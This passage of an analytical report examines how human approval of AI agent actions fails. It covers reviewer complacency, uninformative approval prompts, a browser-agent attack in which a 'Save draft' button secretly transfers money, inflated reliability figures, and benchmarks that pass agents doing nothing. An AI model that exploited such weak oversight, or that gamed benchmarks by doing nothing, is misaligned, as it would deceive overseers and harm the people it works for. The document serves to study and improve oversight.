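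Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants saw 18 requests rather than 50 or more, and each request described the action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants regularly saw requests worth rejecting, while Anthropic's testers saw a single planted danger. The studies also measure different things, since Yan's participants might have noticed an overreach and knowingly accepted it. For example, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling.

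In the same study, a second group saw fewer prompts but blocked no more of the overreach than the first. An automated reviewer let eight harmless actions through and asked this group about the remaining ten, including all seven that went too far. The group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. A third group first wrote general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. All three groups reported a high sense of control. These were short sessions with no real money or data at stake, but they suggest that people's sense of control is poor evidence of how much control they have.

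### Mistakes that look like finished work

Dissanayake and colleagues studied mistakes that are closer to the Meridian problem, because nothing about them looks dangerous. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, the code had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and a comment pointed out the issue. The last two had what the researchers called "silent defects", where the code was wrong but passed the tests. They had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

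Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. They usually didn't know when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 misses with a confidence rating (79%), they rated their confidence four or five out of five. Programming skill helped. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

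Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking. The researchers traced each of the 71 tasks to see where the checking broke down:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
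| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The biggest drop is between the first two rows, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own work. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a cancelled charge was reasonable but wouldn't reveal the problem, while a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A clerk can make the same kind of mistake by comparing the €48,000 with the invoice. The amount is correct, so the payment feels safer, but the clerk still hasn't checked which Meridian should receive it.

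Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better sign of whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed another rated their thoroughness almost a point higher out of five, on average, for the one they caught.

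A recent visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Complacency research would predict this, since a single success could be enough to restore trust. However, the evidence is thin because only six people were in the group with a correct task in between, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Over the whole experiment, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%).

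Feedback may have a more lasting effect. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They didn't check more often, but they aimed their checks better and interpreted the results more accurately. Practice could account for some of the improvement. The result is still a reason to plant known errors in a reviewer's queue and reveal them afterwards, to train reviewers as well as test them.

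### What an approval request should show

The evidence suggests two problems: people don't look closely, and when they do, the request may not contain what they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) illustrates the second problem with a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. Of the 290 reports the paper analysed, user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports counted in both groups. The paper argues that a long series of prompts nobody can judge drives people to allow everything.

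Adding information helps only if it changes what people notice. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft with twelve people each. In the first, participants used an existing display that listed the agent's actions with summaries and screenshots. For a pizza order with garlic puffs and fries, the agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, when the agent had added only two. The participant read the log and believed it. In the second study, a list of requirements and assumptions did best, but participants also took longest with it, spending about nine minutes on each wrong answer.

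In their last test, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used a fuller interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant step and screenshot. Participants who correctly spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with this interface, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary one.

As the previous section described, accuracy barely changed, and people who missed an error were more confident in the wrong answer. Judging from the detailed figures, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in overall accuracy came from two correct answers that people wrongly rejected with the ordinary display. So the new interface helped people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more. With twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Participants could also use a web browser and often did the task themselves,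 which may have hidden differences between the displays.

The pizza order points to a more basic requirement, which is that the request must describe what will actually happen. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, designed an approval request for agents that use web browsers, where a malicious page can mislead both the agent and the person. In one of their tests, a button labelled "Save draft" really transfers 5,000 to a criminal's account. A request based on the label would ask the user to approve saving a draft. Their card works differently:

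1. The software reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form that the browser is about to submit, ignoring the button's label and the agent's description.
2. It compares these details with the user's original instruction and flags a recipient or amount that the user never mentioned. It also flags any submission when the user only asked for information.
3. It displays the card in the browser's own interface, which the web page can't alter, with "Deny" as the default.
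4. It reads the recipient and amount again when the form is submitted, and cancels the action if either has changed since the approval.

The researchers tested the card with several language models on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Without an approval step, 78% of the attacks succeeded. An ordinary approval request based on the page's label reduced this only to 72%, while the card reduced it to zero. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with the card as without it.

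But no people took part. A program stood in for the person who saw the card, and it rejected every action with a risk flag. Another stood in for the person who saw the ordinary request, and it rejected an action only if its description contained an alarming verb that wasn't in the task. The zero therefore shows that the card exposed the attacks, not that a person would respond to the flag. The researchers acknowledge this and call for a study with real users. Anthropic's trial is a reason for caution, since its testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though the danger was plainly visible.

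The card would also be only a partial remedy for the Meridian payment. It would accurately show where the money was going, but it checks the payee by whether the user mentioned it. That check can't distinguish the right supplier from the wrong one, because both match the clerk's instruction if the payment form contains the name "Meridian Ltd", and neither does if it contains only an account number. The card also has no place to show that a second record exists.

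A good approval request would therefore need to combine several features. Salerno and colleagues recommend making consequences and reversibility clearer, and letting people distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach. Some of the Microsoft participants similarly wanted to propose an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting. Applied to the Meridian invoice, these ideas give a request like this:

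| What to show | In the Meridian case | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The action exactly as it will run | €48,000 to Meridian Ltd in Cork, with the bank account number | Irshad and colleagues |
| Where each detail came from | The amount is on the invoice; the agent chose the supplier | Irshad and colleagues |
| The assumption and the alternative | A second Meridian Ltd, in Leeds, also matches | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
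| What happens if it is wrong | The company may not get the money back | Salerno and colleagues |
| Responses other than yes and no | "Pay the other one", "Find out first", "Stop matching suppliers by name" | Salerno and colleagues; Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |

For a payment this size, the third row matters most because it shows the clerk the one check that could reveal the mistake. It should also be short. Participants in the Microsoft studies complained of too much text even when they liked the features, and a clerk who has to search a full page for the second supplier may miss it.

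None of these studies tested the whole combination on people. The closest evidence is the experiment by Hossain and colleagues described earlier. Better information helped substantially in that experiment, but reviewers who had all of it still approved about one in three forbidden actions.

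## What does human approval do to a reliability figure?

To report how reliable the Meridian agent is, a company can most easily use the share of proposed payments that the clerks approved, because the harness already logs every decision. With more work, it can count how many payments went to the right supplier. Both figures measure the agent and the clerks together, and both can make the agent look better than it is.

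The approval figure counts missed errors as successes. When a clerk approves a payment to the wrong Meridian, the log records another accepted proposal. The results figure credits the agent with the clerk's corrections. If the clerk notices the mistake and corrects the payee, the right company gets paid and the task counts as a success, although the agent got it wrong.

Neither figure covers much of what engineers mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows four dimensions from safety-critical industries. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether the system can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety is how bad the consequences are when it does. The paper argues that a more capable agent isn't automatically more reliable, so each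 dimension needs its own measurement. The Meridian agent's 70% is information about predictability, which an approval rate leaves out.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices. In 200 of them one step is ambiguous, as with the two Meridians, and the agent silently guesses. It guesses wrongly 30% of the time and gets everything else right, so it makes 60 wrong proposals. A clerk reviews every payment, never rejects a correct one, and fixes every error they catch.

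The outcome now depends on the clerk's catch rate. The table uses the two rates from Anthropic's trial, 13.6% for the testers and 89% for the automated check. Those rates were measured on dangerous commands and are only illustrations here.

| | No review | 13.6% caught | 89% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Caught and fixed | 0 | 8 | 53 |
| Wrong payments made | 60 | 52 | 7 |
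| Proposals accepted | – | 99.2% | 94.7% |
| Payments that are right | 94.0% | 94.8% | 99.3% |

The agent is the same in all three columns. With the less attentive clerk, the company could report that people accepted 99.2% of the agent's proposals, even though 52 suppliers are still waiting for money that was sent elsewhere. The more attentive clerk stops most of the wrong payments, which lowers the acceptance rate. A manager who judged the agent by its acceptance rate would therefore think it performed better with the clerk who missed more errors.

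The general formulas are short. Let e be the share of proposals that are wrong and c the catch rate:

- The agent alone is right in 1 − e of the tasks.
- The clerk accepts 1 − ec of the proposals.
- The final result is right in 1 − e(1 − c) of the tasks.

The acceptance rate therefore exceeds the agent's own success rate by e(1 − c), the share of missed errors. The final success rate exceeds the agent's own rate by ec, the share of corrected errors. The two gaps add to e, which is six percentage points in the example. At a 13.6% catch rate, the acceptance rate is inflated by 5.2 points and the final success rate by 0.8. At an 89% catch rate, the acceptance rate is inflated by 0.7 points and the final success rate by 5.3. Careful review is worthwhile, but it shifts the distortion from the acceptance rate to the final success rate without removing it.

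The averages also don't show where the errors are. The agent is always right on the 800 routine invoices. On the 200 ambiguous ones, it is right 70% of the time alone, 74% with the less attentive clerk and 97% with the more attentive one. If the company bought a competitor and half its invoices became ambiguous, the agent's success rate working alone would fall from 94% to 85%, even though the agent hadn't changed.

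### What an approval log leaves open

In practice the company knows neither e nor c. If the clerk never rejects a correct payment, the log gives only their product, the rejection rate:

r = ec

The same rejection rate can result from many combinations of the agent's error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose two companies have identical approval logs, in which clerks rejected 3% of the agent's proposals. At the first company, the agent is wrong 3% of the time and the clerks catch every error, so all the payments are right. At the second, the agent is wrong 22% of the time and the clerks catch 13.6% of the errors, so about 19% of the payments are wrong.

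If clerks also reject a share f of the correct proposals, the rejection rate becomes ec + (1 − e)f, and even more combinations of e, c and f produce the same 3%.

Trends in the rejection rate are just as ambiguous. If the share of errors a clerk caught fell from 17% to 5% over a long session, as it did for the testers in Anthropic's trial, and the agent was still wrong 6% of the time, the rejection rate would drop from about 1% to 0.3%. On a dashboard, the agent would appear to make about a third as many errors as before.

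Extra detail in the log helps somewhat. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* accepts a claim of human approval only where the log shows that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. But even a slow, careful reviewer can miss a problem that the approval request doesn't mention.

To estimate the error rate, a company needs evidence from outside the log. It could compare 200 randomly chosen approved payments with their delivery notes. This would turn up no wrong payments at the first company and about 39 at the second. The auditor needs better information than the clerk had, or they will repeat the clerk's mistakes.

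### Many steps and more than one reviewer

Most agents take several steps per task, so their per-step success rate can be much higher than the share of tasks they complete without error. If each step is right with probability p and errors are independent, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 94% of steps right completes a ten-step task without error only 54% of the time. A reviewer who checks every step and catches 13.6% of errors raises this to 59%, and one who catches 89% raises it to 94%. With the weaker reviewer, the company could report that people approved 99.2% of all steps, although about four in ten tasks contained a mistake.

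The formula assumes that errors are independent, but an agent's errors often aren't. After paying the wrong Meridian, the agent may email that company a payment notice, mark the invoice as settled and close the task. Next month it may treat the payment as evidence that this Meridian is the usual supplier. When errors cluster like this, more tasks finish without any error than the formula predicts, but a task that goes wrong contains several. The later errors are also harder to catch, because a clerk who compares the payment notice with the payment will find that they match.

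Adding a second reviewer has a similar problem. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 20% do. In general:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The last term matters most. A purchasing manager who reads the same request as the clerk, "Pay Meridian Ltd €48,000?", can't see the second supplier either. The agent and the clerk may also rely on the same wrong information. If the supplier list has an old address for the company in Leeds, the agent will use it to choose the wrong record, and a clerk who carefully checks the address against the list will confirm the choice. Phoning whoever ordered the goods is a more independent check because it doesn't rely on the list.

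Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of whether the human testers and the automated check miss commands independently. The testers rejected 137 (14.6%) of the 937 dangerous commands that the check blocked, but only 6 (5.2%) of the 116 that it let through. They were therefore about a third as likely to reject a dangerous command when the check had missed it. If the misses had been unrelated, about 100 commands would have got past both, and 110 did. The difference is small because the testers caught so few commands. If both reviewers caught most dangerous commands, a shared blind spot would account for most of the remaining errors.

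### Benchmarks that reward a lucky guess

Benchmark scores can also mislead, even though usually nobody corrects the agent during the test. Most benchmarks supply complete instructions and grade only the result. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement therefore scores the same as one that asked. If the benchmark has nobody to answer questions, asking can lower the score. On the Meridian invoice, for example, an agent that guesses would pass about 70% of the time, while one that stops to ask would never finish.

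How the benchmark combines repeated runs makes a large difference. A score called pass@k gives the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the probability that all k succeed. If the agent guesses afresh each time and is right 70% of the time, its pass@3 is 97% and its pass^3 is 34%. The first score would be reasonable for a programmer who can try three solutions and keep the one that works. A company that pays invoices gets one attempt at each, and can't keep the best of three payments. (An agent that always makes the same guess would pass every attempt or none, and repeating the test would not expose the guess at all.)

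A benchmark can also pass an agent that does no work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found this in τ-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks. τ-bench checks whether the database ends in the correct state and, for some tasks, whether the agent's reply contains required text. In one task, a customer wants a refund for a flight, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that ignores the customer also passes.

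Consistency alone is a poor measure of reliability. An agent that returned immediately without doing anything passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Its score was the same for any number of repeated attempts because it behaved identically every time. An agent that got each airline task right 70% of the time would have a pass^3 (the chance of passing a task in all three attempts) of 34%, slightly worse than the agent that did nothing.

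The same flaw affects transfers to a person. An agent that transferred every airline customer to a human would also leave the database unchanged, so it would pass the same tasks under a rule that checks only the database. A transfer may be sensible in some of those tasks, but in others the agent should have been able to refuse the request itself.

Any benchmark that allows transfers needs a rule for counting them, and the rule can change which agent scores higher. If the same 1,000 invoices were processed without a reviewer, one agent might guess on the 200 ambiguous ones, and another might transfer all 200 to a clerk.

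| How the benchmark counts a transfer | Agent that guesses | Agent that transfers |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 94% | 80% |
| As a success | 94% | 100% |
| Not at all | 94% of 1,000 tasks | 100% of 800 tasks |

Counting transfers to a human as failures favours the agent that sends 60 payments to the wrong company. Counting them as successes would give a perfect score to an agent that transferred everything. Readers can only interpret the result if they know both how often the agent transferred and how often it was right when it didn't.

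### How much the same agent's score can change

In *HAS-BENCH*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how human participation affects an agent's score. They adapted 397 tasks from existing benchmarks in six fields so that a person, simulated by a model, held information, opinions or authority that the agent might need. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, played the person and also judged results that needed a grader. The agent in the comparisons below was GPT-4.1 too, so the agent, the simulated person and the grader may share blind spots of the kind described above. The researchers repeated part of the work with other models playing the person, and had real people check a sample of the scenarios.

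The coding and research tasks had three levels of human participation. At the lowest, the agent worked alone. At the middle level, the agent and the person were equal partners who could exchange questions, comments and permissions. At the highest, the person also volunteered relevant information at a fixed point.

| | Agent alone | Equal partners | Person volunteers information |
|---|---|---|---|
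| Coding (115 tasks) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research (30 tasks) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

A company could truthfully advertise a 70% success rate on the research tasks for an agent that completes 13% of them without human help. The claim is fair if the buyer will have the same kind of person available to help, but it would badly mislead someone who planned to leave the agent running unattended overnight.

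Human help also caused some failures. At the highest level, the agent solved 27 tasks that it had failed as an equal partner, but failed 13 that it had previously solved. On the research tasks, it gained 8 and lost 7, so the losses cancelled almost all of the benefit. Wu and colleagues examined the losses and found that the person had stepped in too early or supplied redundant or distracting information.

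Similar losses lie behind the step from working alone to equal partnership. The paper gives success rates and the share of failed tasks that a partner rescued, from which the underlying counts follow:

| Field | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with a partner | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 31 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Bargaining | 27 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Coding | 115 | 45 | 60 | 24 | 9 |
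| Research | 30 | 4 | 20 | 17 | 1 |
| Retail | 94 | 32 | 40 | 16 | 8 |
| Telecom | 100 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| **Total** | **397** | **90** | **141** | **73** | **22** |

With a partner, the agent failed four of the five airline tasks it had solved alone, and its success rate on the airline tasks fell from 16.1% to 9.7%. Its average partial credit rose from 46.4% to 56.9%, so the partner helped with parts of the tasks even though fewer were fully correct. Each task ran only once at each level, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Wu and colleagues left the service and bargaining fields out of the three-level comparison because the customer or negotiating partner in those tasks holds information that nobody else has, which makes the comparison unfair to an agent working alone.

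The worked example assumed that the clerk never spoils a correct payment, but these results suggest that assumption may not hold. Suppose the clerk with the 13.6% catch rate also changes 1% of the agent's 940 correct proposals to name the wrong supplier. The clerk then fixes 8 payments and ruins 9, so the company would have done slightly better without any review.

The kind of help also mattered when Wu and colleagues allowed only one kind at a time. On tasks where the agent lacked information, clarification turned 48% of the failures into successes, while control (approving, vetoing or taking over actions) did so for 33%. On tasks where an action needed permission, control prevented every unauthorised action, but with clarification the agent avoided them on only 51% of tasks.

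The score also changed when the researchers kept the agent, tasks and permissions the same and varied only how the simulated person tended to interact. The gap in success between the best and worst of three personalities was 22 percentage points in coding, 33 in research and 63 in bargaining, but less than seven in the three service fields. So a company that tests its agent with a carefully chosen pilot team may see quite different results when the rest of its staff use it.

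### The precedent of driverless cars

Makers of driverless cars have faced the same measurement problem for more than a decade. California required companies to report each year how often their test cars "disengaged". According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), this meant that the self-driving mode switched off because the technology failed or because safety required a person to take control. The requirement applied only to testing permits, so companies didn't have to report disengagements during commercial service under a deployment permit.

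Reported disengagement rates fell quickly. Waymo (2019) reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles for 2018, half the previous year's rate. Its competitor Cruise averaged one per 28,520 miles in 2020, according to The Robot Report, which noted that companies counted their own disengagements. Cruise later reported nine in 863,111 miles, or one per 95,901 miles, according to *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved* by the chip company EnSilica.

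The companies said the disengagement figure meant little. Claims Journal (2020) quoted Waymo's view that it gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities. Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. A spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which collected the reports, said they weren't meant for comparing companies.

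Disengagement counts also left out much of the human help. In November 2023, shortly after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet and California withdrew the company's driverless permits, the *New York Times* reported that Cruise workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt replied, according to Teslarati, that cars started remote assistance sessions that often but resolved many of them before a person looked. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* reports the figures Cruise then gave. A session typically occurred every four to five miles, cars were in a session 2–4% of the time, and there was about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

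Cruise could describe its cars as needing a person every 96,000 miles, counting disengagements, or every four to five miles, counting remote sessions, a difference of about 20,000 times. In a disengagement someone switches off the self-driving system, while in a remote session someone might identify an object or suggest a way around roadworks. The figures also come from different periods. Both can be accurate, but the first figure doesn't show that an assistant with 20 cars might be in sessions for up to 80% of a shift (20 × 4%).

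Waymo has since disclosed how many people it employs for this work, but not how often they help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week. The cars request information, and the software can use or reject the answer. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a US-based team for crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car.

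These numbers give a rough upper limit on how much help each ride receives. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. The real figure must be lower, because staff also wait between requests and deal with incidents. The help could be a few seconds on every ride or several minutes on one ride in ten, which would be very different for a passenger.

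In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote staff help their cars. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which Markey's office published the following month. Markey argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, but a car that asks for help often may be more cautious than one that asks rarely. Without the figures, nobody outside the companies can tell which is the case.

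A person's answer can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the US transport accident investigator's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was loading children. There was no crash. A count of human interventions would include this as one more answered request, but would not show that the car had correctly stopped before the assistant answered.

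California dropped disengagement reports in April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because companies had to include precautionary and routine interventions. A company that told its test drivers to take over at the first doubt would therefore look worse than one that told them to wait.

Companies must now report system failures, hard braking, total miles and "immobilizations". An immobilization is a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Except for the braking data, these reports cover commercial service as well as testing. They should tell us more about serious failures than disengagements did. But a stop doesn't count as an immobilization if the car gets advice from a remote assistant and then drives on by itself, so the reports still don't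 show how often the cars depend on advice.

### What an honest figure states

The driverless-car figures went wrong mainly because one number had to stand for both the machine's ability and the human help. For an agent, five numbers would separate them:

- **Unaided success** is the share of tasks the agent gets right without an answer or correction from a person. To measure it, the harness has to save the agent's original proposal before anyone edits it.
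- **Assisted success** is the share of tasks that end up right with human help, including tasks that the help spoiled.
- **Human minutes** include the time people spend on approvals that change nothing.
- **Questions asked** include transfers, since these also pass work to a person.
- **Errors found later** are mistakes that came to light after approval. They need a cut-off date, because a supplier may take weeks to complain about a missing payment.

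Suppose the company compares its present agent with one that asks the clerk about every ambiguous invoice. With either agent, every payment needs the clerk's approval, and the catch rate is still 13.6%. Each approval takes 20 seconds, and each answer takes two minutes. The clerk knows all the answers, and the company eventually finds every error.

| For 1,000 invoices | Agent that guesses | Agent that asks |
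|---|---|---|
| Unaided success | 94.0% | 80.0% |
| Assisted success | 94.8% | 100% |
| Human minutes | 333 | 733 |
| Questions asked | 0 | 200 |
| Errors found later | 52 | 0 |

The approval rates would be 99.2% and 100%, so the two agents would look almost equal. On unaided success alone, the agent that guesses would look better. With all five numbers, the company can see that the second agent takes 400 more minutes of the clerk's time and prevents 52 wrong payments, or about eight minutes for each. For invoices of €48,000 the second agent is an easy choice, while for invoices of €5 it might be cheaper to accept the errors.

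## When should an agent pause and ask?

An agent should ask a person when the answer is likely to save more than the question costs. That depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the agent's own choice is right
- q, the chance that the person's answer is right
- L, the loss from a wrong choice
- C, the cost of asking, including the person's time and the delay

If the agent acts alone, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks and follows the answer, the expected loss is (1 − q)L, plus C for the question. Asking is cheaper when

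(1 − q)L + C < (1 − p)L

which rearranges to

p < q − C/L

The value of asking is (q − p)L − C, where p is the agent's chance of being right, q is the person's, L is the loss from a wrong decision, and C is the burden of asking. The agent's confidence alone can't determine whether it should ask, because an unsure agent gains nothing by asking a person who would also be guessing.

### A question and an approval prompt compared

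Suppose paying the wrong Meridian costs the company €2,000 on average. This is far less than €48,000 because the company usually gets the money back and loses only some staff time and a late fee. Asking costs €20, so C/L is 0.01.

If the clerk answers "Which Meridian sent this invoice?" correctly 95% of the time, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 94% sure of the answer. When the agent is 70% sure, asking is worth (0.95 − 0.70) × €2,000 − €20, or €480.

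The prompt "Pay Meridian Ltd €48,000?" is worth much less than the direct question. If the clerk catches 13.6% of wrong payments, the catch rate in Anthropic's trial, the prompt raises the chance of a correct payment only from 70% to about 74%. That makes it worth about €62 after its €20 cost. If the agent is 95% sure, the prompt saves €13.60 and costs €20. At that confidence, the direct question isn't worth asking either, because the clerk is right no more often than the agent.

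The result depends on the stakes. If the company could never recover the €48,000, even the prompt at 95% would be worth about €306.

Of the previous section's 1,000 invoices, the agent is always right on 800 and 70% sure on the other 200. Asking for approval of every payment gains about €12,300 on the ambiguous invoices but wastes €16,000 on the routine ones. Asking the direct question about only the 200 ambiguous invoices gains €96,000. Asking for approval every time would break even if each approval cost about €16, and a quick click may well cost less. A company may also require a signature for other reasons, such as preventing fraud.

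### Chow's rule and learning to defer

A well-known earlier version of this rule comes from C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied programs that sort inputs into categories and can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states that under Chow's rule, the program should decline when the highest probability it assigns to any category is no more than 1 minus that penalty. This is the rule above with q = 1 and the loss from an error set to 1. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explicitly states this rule's assumption that whoever takes over is always right.

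For the Meridian invoice, Chow's rule would have the agent ask whenever it is less than 99% sure. If the clerk is right only 95% of the time, asking when the agent is between 94% and 99% sure costs more than it saves. Chow also assumed that the program knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research showing that the rule works poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off.

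"Learning to defer" drops the assumption of a perfect expert. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe how it trains a model and a rule for handing over cases together. With r = 1 for a case that goes to the expert and r = 0 otherwise, training minimises the average of

(1 − r) × model's loss + r × (expert's loss + cost of asking)

The system learns to hand over the cases where the expert would improve the result enough to justify the cost. These aren't always the cases where the model is least sure. If a bad scan leaves both the agent and the clerk 55% sure of the supplier, asking the clerk wastes €20. The purchasing manager who placed the order may be right 98% of the time, so asking her or him is worth about €840. A simple confidence threshold can't distinguish between these two situations. Some common confidence-based training methods can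 fail to find the best rule even with unlimited data.

A broader version of the same idea compares whole questions. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model estimate what the user might want and simulate the possible answers to each question. The method then calculates how much better the agent's best action would be, on average, after hearing the answer. It subtracts a penalty for asking and chooses the question with the largest remaining gain. If no question has a positive gain, the agent acts without asking. A question about the payment reference would have no value here if the answer couldn't change who gets the money.

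Dong and colleagues tested this on tasks that included guessing an animal, worth 1 point, and diagnosing a disease, worth 10. If the agent loses 0.1 points per question and always gets a correct answer, it should stop asking at 90% confidence for the animal and 99% for the disease, so one threshold can't suit both. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

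### What a question really costs

Questions take up people's attention as well as their time. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score the attention each question takes. Each question counts as one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. When people compared conversations with equal numbers of questions and saw a difference in effort, their choice of which took more matched the score 75% of the time. In simulated customer service, a limit of one to three questions per task cut the attention score by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward.

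Each prompt also makes later prompts less valuable. In Anthropic's trial, the catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 prompts. If the rate falls steadily, each prompt lowers it by about 0.24 percentage points, which reduces the value of every later prompt about a payment the agent is 70% sure of by €1.44. With ten such payments still to come, one unnecessary prompt costs €14.40 in addition to the clerk's time. This estimate may be too high, because differences between the testers could explain part of the fall.

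*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that the effect of an interruption on a task depends on its timing. An agent that waits may find the answer itself, perhaps in a delivery note, but it has to ask before it makes the payment. If it is still only 70% sure after paying, the payment is just as likely to be wrong, but an answer can do little more than help the company request its money back sooner. Lin and colleagues therefore favour judging an intervention by how much it would improve the outcome, not by the risk alone.

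### How the agent can recognise the moment

In practice nobody hands the agent the true values of p and q. Designers use various signals in their place, and each can fail.

| Trigger | The agent stops when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The action is of a listed type, such as a payment | It ignores how sure the agent is |
| Stated confidence | The agent reports a figure below a threshold | Agents tend to be overconfident |
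| Disagreement between samples | Repeated runs give different answers | All the runs can share a mistake |
| Conformal prediction | More than one answer remains plausible | The guarantee is an average and needs new cases to resemble old ones |
| Separate classifier | Another model judges the action unsafe or unauthorised | The classifier may lack the facts that reveal the error |
| Stronger model first | The weaker agent seems likely to fail | The stronger model may lack the same information |

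Fixed rules are easy to audit and don't rely on agents to judge the stakes, which they seem to do poorly. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, instructions that signalled widespread, irreversible damage barely reduced how often agents acted. But people loosen rules that interrupt them too often. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code.

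Asking the agent how sure it is takes little compute, but Lin and colleagues report that models tend to give high, round numbers, and that training on human preferences may make this worse. When they tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. If the Meridian agent reports 95% when it is right 70% of the time, it will pay without asking, even though asking is worth €480. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for when a junior model should defer to a stronger one, and proves that the threshold's success depends on accurate confidence. The paper leaves open whether current models are accurate enough.

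Running the agent 20 times and comparing its choices avoids asking it for a number, but costs about 20 times as much. It can also be hard to tell whether two actions agree. Lin and colleagues point out that different database queries may return the same result, and identical calls may return different results if something changes between them. Agreement also doesn't prove the choice is right. If an old address in the supplier list points to the wrong Meridian, all 20 runs may choose that company.

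**Conformal prediction** turns the agent's probabilities into a list of plausible answers with a statistical guarantee. For example:

1. The company collects several hundred past invoices whose correct supplier it knows.
2. It records the probability that the agent gave to the correct supplier on each one.
3. It finds the level that this probability reached on 95% of the invoices, say 20%.
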